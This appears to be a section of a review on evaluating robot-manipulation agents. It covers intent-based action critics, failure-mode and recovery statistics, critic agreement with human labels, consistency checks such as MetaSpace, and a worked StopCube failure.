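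GeoProbe also shows why an unchanged score can be hard to interpret. With a fixed camera, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon detected movement in all 50 answers about objects that had moved. When the camera also moved a long way between images, they missed 26 and 37 of the movements, respectively. Qwen 3.5 27B missed all 50 in both conditions, so moving the camera could not lower its score.

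## Reading a failed attempt action by action

Replacing one part of an agent shows which kind of error lowers the success rate most across many attempts, but not when a particular attempt went wrong. The success rate doesn't show this either, because it counts each attempt only as a success or a failure. In one attempt at moving three detergent bottles, Yao and colleagues saw GPT-6 Astra place the first bottle within 11 commands. The second bottle fell during the next command. The model used its remaining 92 commands on the second and third bottles, and ran out of steps with two of the three in place.

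### Judging an action by its intent

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined about 130,000 actions by GPT-6 Astra on twelve robot benchmarks. A single action is hard to judge because it has no success condition of its own. An action that leaves the gripper 2 cm above a block failed if the agent meant to grasp the block, but succeeded if the agent only meant to move the gripper closer.

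The agent therefore writes a short intent in the same command as each motion, such as "close the fingers around the second block". On seven of the benchmarks, Du and colleagues ran the attempts, and their software rejected any command without an intent. For the other five, they used published records that already contained such notes. RoboDojo supplied 81% of the actions. Writing intents doesn't seem to change how often the agent succeeds. On 76 matched tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 42 times with the requirement and 42 times without it.

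A critic, also GPT-6 Astra, then receives the task, the intent, the command and images from before and after the motion. For a grasp, it also sees images of the lift that follows, because closed fingers may be holding nothing. It doesn't learn whether the whole attempt succeeded. It gives each action one of these labels:

- Achieved: the action did what the intent described.
- Failed: the images show that it did not.
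- Partial: the action made progress, or the images don't fully confirm success.
- Unverifiable: the images or the intent are too unclear to judge.
- Not applicable: the robot carried out no action that the critic could judge, for example because the software rejected the command.

A missed grasp counts as failed even if the agent picks up the block on its next try. If the agent deliberately loosens its grip to test whether the block is stable, the action counts as achieved.

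### What fails and what the agent corrects

The critic also assigns a failure mode to each failed action. The table covers the 12,163 failures that Du and colleagues followed to the end of the attempt and gives examples from the block task.

| Failure mode | Example | Share of failures | Share the agent recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | The fingers close beside the block | 53.6% | 63.7% |
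| Interference | The forearm knocks over the cup | 22.3% | 59.1% |
| Alignment | The gripper holds the block but sets it down beside the marked region | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| Incomplete motion | The gripper doesn't open fully and the block stays in it | 5.8% | 68.2% |
| Effect | A tool touches the block as intended but doesn't move it | 2.4% | 29.6% |
| Choice | The intent names the second block, but the agent takes the third | 0.2% | 18 of 21 |
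| Unresolved | The action failed, but the images don't show why | Under 0.1% | 2 of 4 |

RoboDojo accounted for 82% of these failures, so the overall percentages mostly reflect that one benchmark. Grasp errors were also the most common kind on eight of the other eleven benchmarks. But alignment errors made up 75% of failures on UniVTAC and 86% on OpenViTac, where many tasks require a tight fit and the agent had only camera images.

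About three in five grasp failures happened as the fingers closed. The gripper often caught only an edge of the object, or closed beside or above it. In these cases the agent had reached the right object but misjudged the last small distance. In another 9.5% of grasp failures, the agent had lost the object but continued the lifting or carrying motion with an empty gripper.

The agent recovered from 57.7% of its failures by the end of the attempt, and from 38.9% within ten actions. A recovery means a later action fixes the problem or works around it, even if the attempt then fails for another reason. For example, after missing a ball inside a cup, the agent lifted the whole cup to pour the ball out. Repeated failures at the same step lower the overall rate. The agent recovered from 76.2% of the failures that were the first in their attempt.

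Among successful attempts, 49.8% contained at least one failed action. Attempts with one or two failed actions succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% for those with three or more. Some of that gap probably exists because harder tasks cause more errors and are also less likely to end in success.

A task can be hard even when few actions fail. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, the critic labelled 8% of actions as failed, compared with 11% on its generalization tasks, although far fewer precision attempts succeeded. Another 29% of the precision actions were only partial. An agent can use up its step budget on small corrections without making a clear mistake.

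Du and colleagues also tried giving the critic's comments to the agent. After the agent failed to water a plant with a spray bottle, they ran two new attempts from the same starting state. The agent received three intents from the failed attempt both times, but it received the critic's comments only once. One comment was that the nozzle still faced away from the plant. The agent succeeded with the comments, but without them it pulled the trigger with the bottle facing the wrong way. There was only one attempt per condition, so the difference could easily be luck.

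### Checking the critic against people

People labelled 400 of the actions using the same information as the critic. They judged that 264 had failed and 136 had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra agreed with them on the outcome 79.3% of the time, and it chose the same failure mode for 80.7% of the actions they considered failed. Without the intents, it agreed on the outcome 25.3% of the time, mostly because it labelled actions unverifiable.

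The annotators then rechecked every action on which they had disagreed with GPT-6 Astra, and accepted its judgement in most cases. Counting those cases as correct raises agreement above 90% on both outcome and failure mode. But they did not recheck the actions on which they had agreed, so the recheck could only raise agreement, and the 90% figure is probably too high.

A model used as both agent and critic may favour its own work or repeat its visual mistakes. If it wrongly detects a block between its fingers during the attempt, it may make the same error when it judges the images.

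Du and colleagues found little sign of favouritism. GPT-6 Astra labelled only 19 of the 264 failed actions as achieved, while Claude Fable 5.2 mislabelled 75. However, the 400 actions came from a pool selected using GPT-6 Astra's own labels, with three actions it had labelled as failed for every one it had labelled as achieved. Any failures it had missed were in the smaller "achieved" group, so the test contained relatively few of them.

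The error rate among its "achieved" labels is more informative. The published accuracies imply that it labelled 91 of the 400 actions as achieved, and people had judged 19 of those 91 (21%) to be failures. Across all twelve benchmarks, it labelled about 97,000 actions as achieved. If 21% of those had also failed, it would have missed more failures than it found. This estimate is rough because the 400 actions may not be representative, and the annotators may have changed their minds about some of the 19.

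Missed failures would affect the recovery figures too. An agent is probably less likely to correct an error it can't see, so the true recovery rate could be below 57.7%. The share of successful attempts that contain a failed action could be above 49.8%.

A different critic would help test this. On the 400 actions, Claude Fable 5.2 got both the outcome and any failure mode right 71.0% of the time, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 71.3%. Du and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, on GPT-6 Astra's labels. It reached 67.8% and cost $0.79 for the 400 actions instead of $26.06, but it may have learned GPT-6 Astra's mistakes. In a simulator, the tester can check directly whether the object rose with the gripper, without relying on a model to interpret the images.

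Yao and colleagues used a rule based on the gripper's state to count lost grips on EBench. They found that GPT-6 Astra lost its grip at least once in 333 of its 510 attempts. Only 273 attempts failed, so at least 60 of the 237 successful ones included a lost grip. This is good independent evidence that the agent often recovers.

### When the intent itself is wrong

The critic labeled only 0.2% of failed actions as contradicting the object, order or category in the agent's stated intent. This shows only that the agent usually acts on the choice it has written down, though Du and colleagues take it as evidence of reliable grounding. If the task requires the second block but the agent writes "grasp the third block" and grasps it, the critic labels the action as achieved. The critic also didn't assess choice errors on RoboDojo's precision tasks, but excluding those tasks would barely change the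 percentage.

About a quarter of the attempts with no failed actions still ended in failure. In some of these, the agent may have run out of steps after making partial progress, or the critic may have missed an error. In others, the agent may have carried out the wrong plan correctly.

A critic that checks each action against its intent can't detect a missing step if the agent never intended to take it. In EBench's dishwasher task, for instance, the robot has to put every bowl inside, and the example given to the agent ends with the door closed. GPT-6 Astra stated an intent to close the door in only one of 20 attempts, and that was the only attempt that succeeded. In seven others, it declared success with the door still open.

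An agent can also lose track of its progress. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes an attempt in which a model had to put a can in a basket and then lift the basket. The model placed the can by turn 2 but returned to that step at turn 6. It later moved on to the basket, then drifted towards an unrelated shoe at turn 35 and never lifted the basket.

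To find such errors, a tester has to compare the intents with the task as well as the actions with the intents. In the block task, the simulator records which block is second from the left, so a program can check whether the agent named that block. The tester can also list the required steps and check whether each appears among the intents. The wording of the intents needs care, because "adjust the gripper" is much easier to achieve than "close around the second block". Zhang and colleagues warn that a model's notes do not establish what caused its behaviour.

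### Success by accident

A wrong intent can even lead to success. Suppose the agent means to take the third block, moves one block too far to the left, and picks up the second, which happens to be the correct one. The benchmark counts the attempt as a success because the correct block ends up behind the cup. Comparing the action with the intent would reveal the accident, but only if the agent had written down which block it wanted.

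*MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. An agent 1.7 metres tall judges a 2-metre doorway to be 1.8 metres high. It walks through safely, so its success hides the error. If it underestimated a 1.8-metre doorway by the same amount, it would judge the height to be 1.6 metres and wrongly turn back.

MetaSpace looks for such errors by asking a model related questions and checking whether its answers fit together. If it says the cup is east of the block, it must also say the block is west of the cup. Other checks combine directions, compare distances, or look for direct contradictions. For depth, the check uses the link between apparent size and distance:

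S₁ ÷ S₂ ≈ D₂ ÷ D₁,

where S is the object's size in each image and D is its distance. If a block looks twice as tall in the first image, the model should say that it is half as far away. The test allows a difference of 0.1 between the two ratios. Nobody has to measure the true distance.

Xu and colleagues generated 30,300 test cases from recorded attempts by household robots, robot arms and drones. Six models scored between 0.44 and 0.52 on a scale where 1 means no inconsistencies. Five people scored 0.96 on a tenth of the cases. The strongest model was GPT-5, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

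Some rules are also stricter than ordinary language. Under one rule, "east" followed by "north" must give "northeast", but a person might reasonably say "north" if the eastward distance is tiny. This seems to be a minor problem, because a manual review of 1,000 reported errors found only nine false alarms, all in the checks on size and depth.

MetaSpace tests answers to questions, not movements, so an inconsistent answer doesn't prove that a successful movement was lucky. But a tester could apply the same idea to actions. In a row of five blocks, "second from the left" and "fourth from the right" mean the same block, so the agent should pick up that block when given either instruction. If it succeeds with only one wording, that success is weak evidence that it can count positions.

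An agent can be consistent and still be wrong. One that always confuses left and right would choose the fourth block from the left under both instructions. In a comparison with other tests, MetaSpace missed 8.5% of the errors that reviewers considered important, because the answers were consistent but wrong. The tester therefore also needs some scenes with a known answer.

### A failed attempt at stopping a cube

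Jedlicki and colleagues published images and notes from one of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts at StopCube, the RoboMME task of pressing a button just as a moving cube reaches a target. In this attempt, the agent had to wait until the cube reached the target for the second time. The table applies Du and colleagues' labels to the published steps.

| Simulated time | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
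| 2.05 s | The cube reaches the target for the first time, and the gripper moves above the button | Achieved, if that was the intent |
| 2.95 s | The agent intends to lower its closed fingertips to just above the button and commands a height of 5.8 cm | Achieved |
| 4.15 s | It writes that the next crossing will be the second, and intends to move closer "without pressing yet", at 3.8 cm | Failed: interference |
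| 4.95 s | The button is down, the cube is still short of the target, and the attempt ends | No new action to label |

The agent never received the last image, so it could not respond. The success rate would show only a failed memory task, but the published times suggest that the agent counted correctly. The first crossing came at 2.05 seconds and the second was due at 6.0 seconds, so the next crossing after 4.15 seconds was the second.

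"Interference" describes the unwanted contact but not its cause. The agent may have misjudged the button's height, or the arm may have gone lower than the agent commanded. To find out, a tester should first compare the gripper's recorded height with the commanded 3.8 cm. If the gripper went lower, the error came from the motion software or the arm's control. If it stopped at 3.8 cm, the agent chose too low a height.

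In the second case, the tester could rerun the scene and tell the agent the height at which its fingertips touch the button. If the early presses stop, the agent probably lacked that information or couldn't judge it from the images. The same test would suit all twelve StopCube failures with unintended contact, because the agent commanded between 3.2 and 4.0 cm each time.

The agent might still fail if it avoids early contact, because its other eleven StopCube failures were late presses. The rerun should record when each press happens as well as whether the attempt succeeds, because the success rate would not change if an early press became a late one.
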